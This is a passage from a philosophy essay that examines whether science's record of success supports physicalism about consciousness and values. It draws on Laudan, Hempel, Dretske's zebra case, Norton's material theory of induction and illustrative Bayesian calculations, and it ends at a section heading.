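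Selection also works only if the pool contains a success to select. Among 15,000 children, one is almost certain to guess a number correctly, but nothing guarantees that any natural theory will fit the facts. If angels pushed the planets about as they pleased, astronomers could have tried natural theories for centuries without finding one that worked. Prasetya assumes, correctly, that natural theories can succeed in a world with supernatural beings. But they would be much less likely to succeed if those beings often interfered, so their success is strong evidence against such a world.

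### Whether scientists adopted the rule because it worked

Defenders of the rule that scientists should look only for natural causes disagree about why scientists should follow it, and the reason affects whether science's past success is evidence. Boudry, Blancke and Braeckman, in *How not to attack Intelligent Design Creationism*, distinguish two versions. On the intrinsic version, science deals only with natural causes by definition. The American judge John E. Jones relied on this version in 2005 when he ruled that intelligent design, the theory that an intelligent designer produced some features of living things, is not science. On the provisional version, scientists look for natural causes because natural explanations have succeeded and supernatural ones have failed, and strong enough evidence could change the policy.

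McIntosh's point applies to the intrinsic version, because a rule that holds by definition can't also be a lesson from experience. Boudry and colleagues defend the provisional version, arguing that supernatural explanations could not have failed unless they could also have succeeded, and that researchers have tested some of them. They cite a trial of prayer for 1,802 heart bypass patients, which Herbert Benson and colleagues published in 2006. Among patients who didn't know whether strangers were praying for them, 52 per cent of those the strangers prayed for had complications, compared with 51 per cent of the others.

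Researchers have tested claims about non-physical minds in the same way. Since the Society for Psychical Research began in London in 1882, many people have run experiments on telepathy without finding an effect that others could reliably reproduce. These were fair tests, and their failure counts against minds that act at a distance from their bodies, but not against Chalmers's laws, which don't predict telepathy.

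Gregory Dawes (2011) puts the provisional version most clearly in *In Defense of Naturalism*. He thinks the only non-negotiable requirement is that an explanation rest on evidence any capable observer could check. Scientists could accept God as a cause on that basis, as they accept quarks, but they set theistic explanations aside because none has met the requirement in more than four hundred years. Historians likewise ignore reports of alien abduction, and nobody accuses them of a bias toward earthly explanations.

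Lowder adds that people preferred natural causes long before anyone called this a rule of science. In The Secular Frontier's *The Evidential Argument from the History of Science, Part 5*, he quotes Draper's example of the prophet Samuel, who hears a voice in the temple and considers that it might be God only after repeatedly trying to find a human speaker. Atheists did not impose the rule either. According to McDonald and Tro's *In Defense of Methodological Naturalism*, theists were often the ones who turned to natural explanations, because these worked.

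Some philosophers reply that scientists couldn't have tried theistic explanations and dropped them, because the sciences have always studied the causal structure of the natural world and never used divine action as an explanation. On their account, the rule against such explanations is as old as science.

The word "never" is too strong. In the *Opticks*, Newton wrote that small irregularities in the planets' orbits would build up until the system needed "a Reformation", which he expected God to provide. In the 1780s Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that the most worrying irregularity, in the motions of Jupiter and Saturn, is an oscillation that reverses itself over about 900 years. Many naturalists also believed that God had created each species separately, until Darwin explained features such as vestigial organs, which made little sense if species were created separately.

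But contests like these are rare. When a critic suggested that a supernatural explanation had won in the case of healings at Lourdes, Lowder required the critic to name a natural explanation that scientists had widely accepted and a supernatural one that they later put in its place. That standard is demanding but fair, and it should also apply when natural explanations win. Spirits in magnets and demons in the sick were popular or religious beliefs for most of their history, and few such beliefs would count as accepted scientific theories that scientists later replaced. The second part of E is still true if it covers everything people used to believe, but there have been far fewer scientific contests than the word "often" suggests.

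### Newton's God and Huxley's contrast

The historian Peter Harrison, in *The birth of naturalism*, doubts that the contrast between natural and supernatural fits earlier science. The word "supernatural" hardly appears in Christian writing before the thirteenth century. Huxley popularised the phrase "scientific naturalism" and took the opposition between naturalism and supernaturalism from German biblical criticism. He then described the whole history of civilisation as a struggle between the two.

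Descartes, Boyle and Newton would not have recognised a struggle between natural and supernatural explanations, because they thought laws of nature were expressions of God's will. Newton's ally Samuel Clarke said that the ordinary course of nature is nothing other than God's will acting continually on matter. Victorian naturalists kept the idea of laws of nature but stopped attributing them to God. Harrison (2018), in *Naturalism and the success of science*, concludes that there may be reasons to be a naturalist but that the history of science is the wrong place to look for them.

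Lowder has a good answer to part of this. When he heard the objection that Christianity ended the habit of seeing spirits in nature by teaching that a single God made an orderly world, he replied that this may explain why people looked for laws, but it doesn't make theism true. Newton's predictions of the tides didn't depend on his beliefs about God, and his successors could drop those beliefs without changing a calculation.

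The same fact limits what naturalists can claim. Prasetya points out that orbits would be the same whether gravity is a direct act of God or a brute fact. The success of Newton's theory therefore can't favour either account, except on grounds of simplicity. Astronomers have refuted only the idea of gods and spirits that act unpredictably in particular places.

### The opposite induction

The history that optimists cite also includes many failures. The best-known list of them is in a 1981 paper by the philosopher Larry Laudan, who argued against scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least approximately true. Laudan listed theories that were successful by the standards of their day but that scientists later rejected, including the humoral theory of medicine, the phlogiston theory, on which burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, and the caloric theory,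 on which heat is a fluid. He said he could extend the list "ad nauseam". Philosophers use the name "pessimistic induction" for the argument that, since so many successful theories were false, the ones scientists accept now are probably false too.

Some rejected theories had made surprising predictions that proved correct. In the 1810s Augustin Fresnel developed a theory of light as waves in an invisible medium, the ether. Siméon Poisson calculated that Fresnel's theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a small disc's shadow, which he thought absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Physicists nevertheless gave up the ether after Einstein's special theory of relativity made it unnecessary.

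McIntosh uses this history against Lowder, arguing that if theory after theory fails and nearly all of them are natural, one could as easily conclude that natural explanations don't work. But scientists replaced each failed natural theory with another natural theory that predicted more, so the failures give no reason to expect a non-natural theory next. The pessimistic induction doesn't undermine Danaher's comparative conclusion, but it is a stronger objection to Rosenberg, who infers from the success of physics that its present picture of reality is true and complete.

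Mizrahi (2013), in *The pessimistic induction*, argues that the induction fails however one interprets it, and calls it "an utter failure". Mizrahi considers three versions:

- As a deduction, it starts from the assumption that success shows truth and tries to derive a contradiction from the history.
- As a generalisation, it infers from Laudan's examples that most successful theories are false.
- As a set of counterexamples, it aims to show that success is not a reliable sign of truth.

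There are good reasons to agree, at least about the last two. A reliable sign can sometimes mislead, as a good medical test does, so a dozen counterexamples don't show that success is an unreliable sign. A generalisation also needs a fair sample, and Laudan picked cases that suited his argument. Most of them date from before 1900, although the great majority of scientists who have ever lived worked after that.

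An optimist who accepts this criticism also has to apply it to the list of magnets, planets and demons. Nobody chose those cases at random either, and there are fewer of them.

### What the list contains

Even if we accept every case on the optimist's list, we still have to say what kind of success each was. The table sorts a dozen cases by outcome.

| What people wanted to explain or believed in | What scientists concluded | Outcome |
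|---|---|---|
| Heat in a gas | It is the energy of moving molecules | Reduction |
| Light | It is an electromagnetic wave | Reduction |
| Chemical bonds | They result from the quantum mechanics of electrons and nuclei | Reduction |
| Heredity | Parents pass on DNA, which cells copy and read | Reduction |
| Cholera | It is an infection by a bacterium | Reduction |
| The planets' orbits | Newton added a gravitational force that acts across empty space | Extension |
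| Electricity and magnetism | Maxwell added the electromagnetic field | Extension |
| The colours of light that atoms give off | Physicists gave atoms a new mechanics, quantum theory | Extension |
| Beta decay, a form of radioactivity | Fermi added a new interaction and used a new particle, the neutrino | Extension |
| Demonic possession | The sufferers were ill, and there were no demons | Explaining away |
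| Witchcraft | The misfortunes had other causes, and nobody had the powers | Explaining away |
| Canals on Mars | Observers had joined faint markings into lines | Explaining away |

The proportions mean very little, since listing more diseases would add reductions and listing more monsters would add cases of explaining away. Some entries are also debatable. One could say that Einstein later reduced gravity to the geometry of space and time, although that geometry was new to physics.

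The types of case matter more than the totals. Scientists made all four extensions in basic physics, to explain how simple things behave. This supports Smart, who thought it incredible that a basic law should apply only to something as complicated as a brain. But two of the reductions required an earlier extension. Maxwell could not identify light with an electromagnetic wave until he had a theory of electromagnetic fields, and physicists could not explain chemical bonds until they had quantum mechanics. Nineteenth-century physics lacked what was needed to explain the chemical bond, and a physicalist who expects to reduce pain to brain activity is assuming that physics now contains everything needed for that reduction.

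### Chomsky on what Newton did

Noam Chomsky argues that seventeenth-century scientists had a definite idea of the physical world as a machine whose parts move each other by contact. Descartes could state a clear mind-body problem because he had this clear idea of body. Newton then showed that the planets don't move this way, because gravity acts between bodies that don't touch. Leibniz condemned gravity as an occult quality, and Newton himself called the idea that matter could act this way unaided "so great an absurdity". Chomsky concludes that Newton overturned the mechanical idea of body and left the idea of mind intact, contrary to the usual view that his science removed the immaterial mind from a mechanical world.

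On this reading, physicists changed their idea of the physical world to fit gravity, rather than reducing gravity to the physical world as they had understood it. They later changed that idea again for fields and quanta. Chomsky also thinks they lowered their aims. Galileo and Descartes had wanted to understand the world as a craftsman understands a clock, while Newton's successors settled for theories they could understand. He therefore thinks science may one day bring the mind into a unified theory, but only after physics has changed in ways nobody can foresee.

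Dawes discusses the similar case of the neutrino. Physicists at first thought it had no mass or size, so neither Descartes nor Newton would have called it matter. Physicists accepted it anyway because it explained the energy that seemed to disappear in beta decay.

Chomsky's account is good history of physics, but it doesn't fit every success. Erwin Schrödinger suggested in *What Is Life?* (1944) that living matter probably involves undiscovered "other laws of physics". Nine years later James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA with ordinary chemistry and X-ray photographs. Biologists have since explained heredity without any new law of physics, and explaining cholera didn't require one either. Physics had to change to explain some subjects but not others, so people who think consciousness is like heredity won't find the example of gravity persuasive.

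### Hempel's dilemma

If physicists keep changing what they count as physical, it is unclear what kind of explanation the record of "physical explanations" covers. The philosopher Carl Hempel stated this difficulty as a dilemma for physicalists. If "physical" means whatever today's physics contains, physicalism is almost certainly false, because today's physics is incomplete. Physicists have not yet reconciled general relativity with quantum mechanics, for example. If "physical" means whatever a finished physics will contain, nobody knows what physicalism means, and that finished physics might include minds.

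The dilemma also applies to the premise that physical explanations have done better than others. By the standard of today's physics, neither Fresnel's ether nor a gravitational force that acts instantly across space is physical, so two famous successes no longer count. If we count as physical anything that a future physics might include, the premise could never have been false. McIntosh illustrates this by supposing that the angel Gabriel had stayed on earth after visiting Mary and let people examine him for two thousand years. Scientists would by now classify him as a natural phenomenon, although nothing about him would have changed.

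Boudry and colleagues see the same problem with "supernatural", and they don't count something as natural just because scientists could detect it. For them, the supernatural is whatever goes beyond the impersonal matter and energy of modern science. Several physicalists similarly define the physical partly as what is not mental at the most basic level. On that definition, physicalism rules out basic entities or laws that involve thought or feeling.

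The most promising version of the argument from past success is that physicists have added forces, fields, quanta and neutrinos to their theories, and none of these thinks or feels, so the next addition probably won't either. But this version has the same weakness as Smart's induction from known laws. Physicists made none of these additions to explain experience, so we would expect them to be non-mental even if Chalmers is right that explaining experience requires a basic law about experience. To learn whether he is right, we would need some cases in which people tried to explain experience and succeeded, and there aren't any yet.

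### Questions still open and questions dropped

The list of successes also leaves out problems scientists haven't solved. Astronomers have had evidence since the 1930s that galaxies contain far more mass than anyone can see, and physicists still don't know what most of it is. Nobody knows how life began, how humans came to have language, or how to combine gravity with quantum mechanics. R.D. Miksa, a critic of Lowder, cites several such problems and suggests that the real theme of the history of science is that each discovery leaves scientists with more to explain.

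A list of open problems is no fairer a sample than a list of solved ones. Scientists remove problems from the list as they solve them, so the hardest ones remain. McIntosh gives too much weight to one of these, the origin of life. He writes that biologists' attempts to explain it have been "an utter failure", and that Pasteur's experiments count against the idea that life came from non-living matter. Pasteur showed that sterilised broth stays sterile if nothing can get into it. His experiments covered flasks over months or years, so they don't show what could happen on a planet over hundreds of millions of years.

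Scientists also stop asking some questions, and hardly anyone counts these as failures. In 1596 Johannes Kepler wanted to know why there were exactly six planets at their particular distances from the sun. He proposed that the five regular solids, such as the cube and the pyramid, fit between the planets' spheres. Later astronomers found more planets, and then planets arranged quite differently around other stars, and concluded that the distances depend on how each system happened to form. They never answered Kepler's question because they found that it rested on a false assumption.

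Radioactivity is a more troubling example. Half the atoms in any sample of carbon-14 will decay within about 5,700 years, but standard quantum mechanics gives no reason why one atom decays today and its neighbour in ten thousand years. Most physicists have accepted that there is no reason. Scientists might treat consciousness in the same way, by finding out exactly which brain processes go with which experiences and then giving up on Chalmers's question of why those processes come with experience at all. If so, later writers might well count consciousness among the successes, although that question would be no closer to an answer.

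### Limits that scientists and mathematicians have proved

Some limits on knowledge are themselves results of science or mathematics. According to relativity, nobody can receive a signal from inside a black hole. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and that a machine could list, leaves some statements about whole numbers undecided. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every computer program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. This is the halting problem, and the proof is short:

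1. Suppose there were a program, H, that always gave the right answer.
2. Then someone could write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text.
3. They could design D to do the opposite, so that it runs for ever if H answers "stops", and stops if H answers "runs for ever".
4. Now give D its own text. If D stops, H said it would, so D runs for ever. If D runs for ever, H said it would, so D stops.
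5. Both are contradictions, so H can't exist.

These results show that science can't answer every question, however successful it has been. They also set a standard for claims that something is beyond science. Turing specified exactly what such a program would have to do and derived a contradiction, rather than arguing from the fact that nobody had found one.

No one has a proof like Turing's about consciousness, since the arguments of Nagel and Chalmers rely on a premise about experience that many physicalists reject. Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" comes closer to Turing's standard because it is a claim about what can be deduced, but it limits only deduction.

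## Does the argument assume what it sets out to prove?

Even if the list of solved problems were a perfectly fair sample of the subjects scientists have finished with, consciousness wouldn't be on it. Someone who weighs a thousand letters can predict the weight of the next letter fairly well, but learns very little about the weight of the next parcel. An optimist who treats consciousness as the next item after planets, magnets and diseases has to assume that it is the same kind of problem. Critics say that anyone who makes this uniformity assumption has already assumed most of what the argument is supposed to prove.

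Every induction assumes something about cases nobody has examined. A doctor who expects a drug to work on the next patient assumes that this patient is like the earlier ones. If that were enough to beg the question, nobody could learn from experience. The critics object that here the assumption is itself in dispute. Smart and Chalmers disagree about whether a pain is the same sort of thing as lightning, whereas nobody doubts that the doctor's next patient is human.

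### Two inductions in one

As Motsinger (2012) explains in *Physicalism and Evidence*, the philosopher Tim Crane made a similar charge against causal closure, the claim that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. Someone who thinks minds move bodies has no reason to grant this claim, so a physicalist who simply starts from it begs the question. Papineau's answer was partly historical. He thought scientists had learned enough about what moves stones and other matter to conclude that mental causes are not among the basic ones.

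Motsinger tries to state the induction behind this answer and finds that it has to be two inductions:

1. Past physical theories did not include such things as experiences, memories and interest rates, so future physical theories won't either.
2. Physical theories have explained more and more, so future ones will explain whatever psychologists and economists now explain by experiences, memories and interest rates.

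Physicalists need past science to support two predictions, that physics will explain the mind and that it will do so without adding experiences to its list of basic things. Either could come true without the other. Physicists could leave experiences out of their theories by never saying anything about the mind, or they could explain the mind by adding experiences, as in Ney's example of physics in the year 3000. Motsinger thinks both inductions are weak because nobody can test them by anything like a controlled experiment. That standard is too strict, since geologists can't rerun the history of the continents either. A better objection is that the two trends are in tension, because physicists came to explain more partly by adding forces, fields and particles to their list of basic things. Steady growth in what physics explains also doesn't guarantee that it will eventually explain everything.

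### Positive instances and a run of heads

Melnyk has a good reply to the claim that the mind is obviously a different sort of case. He thinks people find it unsurprising that everything else is physical only because they have had centuries to get used to the idea. Each kind of rock or species of animal might have been made of its own unique stuff. Aristotle thought that the heavens and the earth had no basic constituents in common. In 1600 nobody had much reason to put a star, a lump of granite and a kidney in the same class, so the things science has already explained also looked unlike each other until scientists found out what they had in common.

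The critics therefore can't rely on how *seemingly* unlike granite pain is. But scientists discovered that stars, granite and kidneys consist of the same basic particles, whose behaviour accounts for what they do, and Chalmers already accepts that this is true of the brain.

Melnyk's positive argument is less convincing. He says that every kind of physical phenomenon is a positive instance of the hypothesis that all phenomena are physical. Each instance is some evidence for that hypothesis and so, he infers, for the claim that mental phenomena are physical. The last step doesn't follow. Suppose someone is going to toss a fair coin 21 times. The chance that all 21 tosses will land heads is about one in two million at the start and one in two after twenty heads. The twenty heads made all 21 landing heads more likely by ruling out twenty other ways for that to fail, but they didn't change the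 chance that the last toss will land heads.

Evidence about twenty subjects supports a conclusion about another only if something connects them. Melnyk's botanical example works well because carnivorous plants share ancestors and cell structure with other plants. He needs a similar connection between things science has already explained, such as kidneys, and conscious experiences, such as the taste of coffee.

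### The zebra and the painted mule

Zanotti treats question-begging as the standard objection to the argument from past success, and he concedes that physicalists can avoid it. In his view, the argument still fails to support physicalism because of "a structural problem of justification transmission". In a transmission failure, an argument's premise is justified only for someone who already has justification for its conclusion.

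The usual example comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A visitor to a zoo sees a striped, horse-like animal in a pen and reasons:

1. That animal is a zebra.
2. If it is a zebra, it isn't a mule that somebody has painted to look like one.
3. So it isn't a painted mule.

The reasoning is valid, and both premises are probably true. But the visitor thinks the animal is a zebra because of how it looks, and a well-painted mule would look the same. Its appearance is good evidence that it is a zebra only if she already has reason to think the zoo doesn't paint its mules. She probably does, since zoos have little to gain from painting mules and a lot to lose. But that reason supports the conclusion directly, and the three steps add no further support.

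The fault is in the zoo visitor's evidence, not in the logic, so better evidence would remove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* makes this point with identical twins. Seeing that a girl looks like Jessica doesn't help rule out that she is Jessica's twin, but a passport certifying that she is Jessica does. The zoo visitor could likewise ask for a DNA test.

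The physicalist in Zanotti's paper argues from science's past success to a prediction, and from that prediction to physicalism. This argument might fail in the same way as the zebra argument. If a "materialistic account" is a correct account on which consciousness is nothing over and above the physical, then the prediction that scientists will produce one implies physicalism, just as being a zebra implies not being a painted mule. But the evidence for the prediction is science's record of success, which would look the same if Chalmers were right. The record therefore supports the prediction only for someone who has another reason to think Chalmers is wrong, and that reason would support physicalism directly.

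The physicalist could predict something weaker, for example that neuroscientists will one day be able to tell from a brain scan exactly what someone is experiencing. The record supports this prediction fairly well, and we can accept it without first settling what experience is. But it doesn't imply physicalism, since Chalmers rejects physicalism and expects the same thing. A prediction strong enough to imply physicalism would go beyond the evidence.

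Philosophers disagree about when transmission fails. According to PhilPapers' *Transmission of Warrant*, some hold that it never fails in a deductive inference, while others think it sometimes does but disagree about when. Some deny that it fails in the zebra argument. A physicalist could agree with them and say that the record justifies physicalism unless someone has a positive reason for doubt, just as the animal's appearance might justify a visitor who has never thought about painted mules in believing it is a zebra.

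But that would not make the argument very useful in a debate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology* separates justifying a conclusion from resolving doubt about it. In its example, Moore holds up his hands to prove that there is a world outside his mind. Some philosophers who like the proof say that it justifies its conclusion but can't help anyone who doubts there is such a world, because that person will also doubt that Moore has hands. Similarly, a physicalist may be justified in believing that scientists will reduce consciousness to something physical, but someone undecided about physicalism has no reason yet to accept the prediction.

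So it matters where the physicalist's prior confidence comes from. Tomasetta (2015), in *Physicalist Naturalism in the Philosophy of Mind*, examines three arguments for physicalism, including the one from the success of science, and finds all three weak. He is also surprised that the conviction often seems to "float free" of any specific argument. For many physicalists, that conviction probably has the same role as the zoo's reputation has for the visitor. But the zoo earned its reputation by being honest about its animals, and physicalists need to say what justifies their confidence about experience.

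### What fact would license the induction

The philosopher of science John Norton (2022) argues in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference* that "inductive inferences are warranted by facts, not by formal schemas". The pattern "some As are B, so all As are B" gives almost no support to its conclusion by itself, because most inferences that fit it are bad.

His main example is Marie Curie, who worked for years to isolate a tenth of a gram of radium chloride. From this one sample she concluded that the substance's crystals in general have the same shape as those of barium chloride. By the same pattern of reasoning, she could have concluded that all radium chloride is in Paris, because her sample was. She was entitled to generalise about the crystals because nineteenth-century chemists had established that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form, a result known as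 Haüy's principle. No such principle covers where a substance is. One sample can be enough to justify a general conclusion if the right background fact is known, though otherwise even a thousand may be worthless.

Norton also denies that one very general fact justifies every induction. John Stuart Mill thought the uniformity of nature did. Norton replies that nature is uniform in some respects and not in others, so every statement of this uniformity is either false or so vague that it has no content.

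Danaher's opening premise, that explanations which have done better so far will probably go on doing better, is the kind of general pattern Norton distrusts. In all the solved cases, physical explanations beat the alternatives, but people could also observe from the outside what they wanted to explain. The cases therefore fit both "scientists can explain everything in physical terms" and "scientists can explain everything that people can observe from the outside in physical terms". Only the first generalisation implies that scientists can explain consciousness in physical terms. To choose between the two, we need a fact about consciousness that justifies one over the other, as Haüy's principle justified generalising about crystals.

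There are several possible reasons to expect consciousness to resemble the things science has already explained. One is that brains consist of the same kinds of molecules as kidneys and evolved in the same way. This is an excellent reason to expect neuroscientists to explain what brains do, but it bears on felt experience only if experience is something brains do, as filtering blood is something kidneys do. Dennett thinks it is, and Chalmers denies it. Another possible reason is causal closure, the principle that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. But a physicalist who has established causal closure doesn't need to appeal to science's past success in explaining planets or magnets.

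Physicalists therefore have one secure fact, which covers only functions, and others that would cover experience but that dualists dispute. Their position isn't hopeless, because scientists often have to begin with an assumption nobody has yet supported. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (2022), Norton says they may use it provisionally if they go on to find evidence for it. Ptolemy worked out the distances of the planets by assuming that their spheres were packed together as tightly as possible, and his figures failed because nobody found independent evidence for the spheres. Later astronomers assumed Copernicus's arrangement instead and got reliable distances, and Newton's theory of gravity then supported the assumption.

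Norton also thinks circles of support are common in science and mostly harmless. For example, archaeologists have used objects of known age to calibrate radiocarbon dating, and then used radiocarbon to correct the dates of other objects.

Neuroscientists can treat the uniformity assumption in the same way, by adopting the hypothesis that experience is a function of the brain and testing it. This doesn't beg the question, but until the hypothesis has independent support, any conclusion they draw from it is as provisional as Ptolemy's distances. The circle in archaeology is harmless because some of the support comes from outside it, since people can count the rings of an old tree without knowing anything about carbon. Physicalists who rely on past success need similarly independent evidence, and more successes with other subjects won't supply it.

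### Why more successes don't help

Some illustrative calculations, using invented probabilities, make the last claim more precise. Norton warns that such calculations can mislead when no facts support the starting numbers, so the point is to see how the answers change when those numbers do.

In the eighteenth century Laplace worked out how confident an unbroken run of successes should make us about the next trial. Suppose that we know nothing about the chance of success beforehand and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability of getting n successes in a row is then 1/(n + 1), and the probability of n + 1 in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next trial will succeed after n successes:

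(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

By Laplace's rule of succession, twenty successes in twenty trials give the next trial a 21/22 chance of success, or about 0.95. An optimist who lists twenty solved problems can apply that figure to consciousness or values only if they are the same kind of problem as those twenty. Laplace knew that the estimate also depends heavily on background knowledge. He used the rule to calculate the odds that the sun would rise the next day, but added that they are far higher for someone who understands what makes it rise.

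Let u be the probability that consciousness is of the same kind as the solved problems, and suppose that if it is not, science has a 0.2 chance of explaining it anyway. Then:

P(science explains consciousness) = u × (n + 1)/(n + 2) + (1 − u) × 0.2

| | 20 successes | 1,000 successes |
|---|---|---|
| u = 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| u = 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Let u be the probability that consciousness is like the other subjects. If u is 0.3, increasing the number of past successes from 20 to 1,000 raises the probability that science will explain consciousness from 0.43 to 0.44. If u is 0.4, that probability is already 0.50 after 20 successes. The result therefore depends almost entirely on u, which is the uniformity assumption expressed as a probability.

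Treating the assumption as a matter of degree answers the crudest form of the charge, because nobody has to assume that consciousness is like the rest. The record could also raise u, but only through cases in which people had strong reasons to think a subject was different in kind and turned out to be wrong. Grew's conviction about life is such a case, but another cured disease is not.

Another calculation compares three hypotheses about the world. The probabilities before looking at the record are again only for illustration.

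- *Physicalism:* there are no exceptions anywhere (0.5).
- *Single exception:* everything is physical except consciousness (0.25).
- *Scattered exceptions:* each subject, including consciousness, has a 10 per cent chance of being an exception (0.25).

If either physicalism or the single-exception hypothesis is true, scientists were bound to find physical explanations for the other subjects, at least if they looked long enough. If exceptions are scattered, the chance of twenty successes in a row is 0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times, which is about 0.12. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of the record, and scaling the results so that they add up to 1, gives:

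| Hypothesis | Before the record | Chance of 20 successes | After the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | 0.50 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Single exception | 0.25 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Scattered exceptions | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The record is very strong evidence against scattered exceptions. Anyone who thinks that nature is full of spirits, vital forces and other non-physical things has to explain why scientists keep failing to find them. But, as defenders of the exclusion argument would expect, the record doesn't support physicalism over the dualist view that consciousness is the only exception. Physicalism was twice as probable as that view before the twenty successes and is still twice as probable after them, and a million successes wouldn't change that ratio.

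The probability of physicalism rises from 0.50 to 0.64, for the same reason that twenty heads raise the probability of 21 heads. But the probability that consciousness is physical falls, from 0.725 to about 0.68. The scattered-exceptions hypothesis gave consciousness a 90 per cent chance of being physical. The record nearly rules out that hypothesis but does not count against the one on which consciousness is certainly not physical. The fall is small and depends on fixing the rate of exceptions at exactly 10 per cent. If the rate is unknown, as in Laplace's rule, the probability rises slightly, from 0.625 to 0.67.

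### Whether simplicity can rule out a single exception

An optimist will object that the hypothesis of a single exception started with far too high a probability. Someone who has seen ten thousand black ravens can always propose that all ravens are black except the next one, and those observations don't rule it out. People can learn from experience only because they give very little weight to exceptions that apply just to unexamined cases. A world with one exception is also more complicated than a world with none, which was Smart's reason for rejecting dualism.

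Suppose, then, that physicalism starts at a probability of 0.7, the single exception at 0.05 and scattered exceptions at 0.25. After twenty successes, physicalism has a probability of 0.90, the single exception 0.06 and scattered exceptions 0.04. That is a strong result for physicalism, but it is still fourteen times as probable as the single exception, just as it was at the start. The probability that consciousness is physical rises only from 0.925 to 0.93, so it is high almost entirely because of the initial preference for simplicity.

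Whether past cases support a conclusion about a new one depends on whether there is a reason to treat the new one as an exception. Nobody has a reason to single out the next raven. But if a chemist has tested twenty metals at room temperature and found them all solid, they can sensibly predict that another metal in a sealed flask is solid too, unless they hear liquid sloshing inside. Mercury is liquid at room temperature, and a chemist who heard it slosh would be wrong to predict a solid because of the other twenty metals.

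In *The argument from revelation against physicalism*, Cortesi traces the best-known arguments against physicalism to an idea philosophers call revelation. According to this idea, people who have an experience, and think about it in terms of how it feels, can thereby know at least part of its nature. Nobody thinks this about water or lightning, which people saw for thousands of years without learning what they are. If revelation is true, a person in pain knows something of what pain is. Since they learn nothing about neurons in this way, Cortesi argues, pain can't just be a matter of neurons. David Lewis agreed that revelation conflicts with physicalism, and he thought it was part of the ordinary notion of experience. He rejected it because "making discoveries in neurophysiology is not so easy!"

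Revelation, the claim that feeling a pain reveals its nature, is far from obvious. Someone can recognise a friend's voice without knowing anything about vocal cords, and perhaps we recognise pain by feeling it without learning its nature. But Revelation is a reason for treating consciousness differently, and dualists did not invent it to escape science's record of success. A physicalist who gives a probability of 0.05 to consciousness being the single exception to that record must already have answered this argument and others like it.

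Physicalists can also point to a specific fact that their view explains more simply. Melnyk notes that researchers never find mental activity without also finding brain activity, even when the person is doing mental arithmetic or imagining a scene. Dualists can predict this too, but Melnyk thinks they would need a huge number of extra laws to do so. He also asks why experiences need a brain at all, since they might have influenced one another directly while the brain only carried signals from the senses and to the muscles.

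Dualists have no good answer to that question, which is a weakness of their view. It is harder to say how serious the weakness is. It would be enormous if they needed a separate law for every shade of red, but Chalmers hopes for a few simple laws. Nobody has written down either set of laws, so we can't count them.

It is also unclear why a simpler theory of the mind should be more likely to be true. In *Physicalism and the burden of parsimony*, Zanotti argues that the most promising justification for preferring simple theories is modesty, meaning that they carry less risk of error. He concludes that modesty doesn't favour physicalism over dualism. This may be because physicalists also risk error when they claim that there is nothing to experience beyond the physical. The most modest course is to say only that experiences depend on brains.

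Another possible justification for preferring simple theories is their past success. But they succeeded in physics, chemistry and astronomy, so extending the preference to consciousness on that basis repeats the argument from past success and needs the same uniformity assumption.

This fits Norton's view that when scientists appeal to simplicity, their conclusions usually rest on facts about the subject. He illustrates this with Galileo's law of falling bodies. In successive equal intervals of time, a falling body covers distances in the ratio 1, 3, 5, 7. Infinitely many rules begin with those numbers, and Galileo seems to have assumed that nature follows a simple one. But he also knew that the ratios stay the same whatever unit of time he used. With a unit twice as long, the distances are 1 + 3, 5 + 7 and 9 + 11, or 4, 12 and 20, which are again in the ratio 1, 3, 5. Only laws in which total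 distance grows as a fixed power of time have this property, and the numbers 1 and 3 are enough to fix the power at 2. These facts about falling bodies therefore determine the law without the assumption that nature is simple.

Causal closure might give physicalists a similar factual reason to exclude an exception that affects the movements of bodies. Against epiphenomenalists, they can appeal only to simplicity. Simplicity reasonably counts in their favour, but how strongly depends on how good one thinks the arguments of Nagel, Jackson and Chalmers are. Someone who finds those arguments fairly convincing has no reason to give the single exception a prior probability of 0.05.

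### How the result changes for values

Descriptive questions about values are the easiest case for an optimist. Moral beliefs and feelings are psychological states that develop in childhood, vary between societies and affect what people do. Scientists have explained other things that develop, vary and have effects. Evolved brains make moral judgements, which is the kind of fact Norton asks for. For these questions u should be high, perhaps 0.9 or more. The exception is explaining what guilt or indignation *feels* like, which raises the same difficulty as explaining any other felt experience.

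Laplace's rule has almost nothing to count for normative questions, such as whether it is ever right to punish an innocent person. None of the twenty successes on the list is a discovery that something is worth valuing, so scientists have no completed trials at this kind of task. Boyd and Railton think that finding out about goodness is a task of the usual kind, so u is the probability that they are right about goodness. Philosophers estimate u by debating the open question argument and Moral Twin Earth, and curing another disease would not change it.

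Transmission failure is also easier to see for values than for consciousness. Suppose researchers measure well-being in many countries and announce that they have found the best way to bring up children. Their data show which methods produce the highest scores, but this is evidence about which method is best only for someone who already has reason to think the scores measure everything that matters. If the researchers then argue that science can answer questions about value because it has found the best method, they resemble the zoo visitor who concludes that the animal isn't a painted mule. Nobody has suggested what the equivalent of a DNA test would be in this case.

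The simplicity reply also loses most of its force, because normative questions would not be the only exception. Mathematics and the norms of evidence, which realists often compare with ethics, aren't physical explanations either. A critic can set normative questions apart without a special clause for them, by saying that causal explanations answer questions about causes and that some questions are about other things.

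Even a very strong case for physicalism would settle little about what is valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that physicalists needn't deny that the world contains moral items, any more than living things. They hold only that whatever the world contains is physical in the end. Railton can therefore be a physicalist who thinks that cruelty is really wrong, and Rosenberg can be a physicalist who thinks that nothing is. Even if physicalism had a probability of 0.90 or 1, we would still have to divide that probability between Railton's view and Rosenberg's. Twenty successes in explaining planets, magnets and diseases wouldn't help us do so, because they are equally probable on both views.

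## What the sciences of consciousness and morality have delivered

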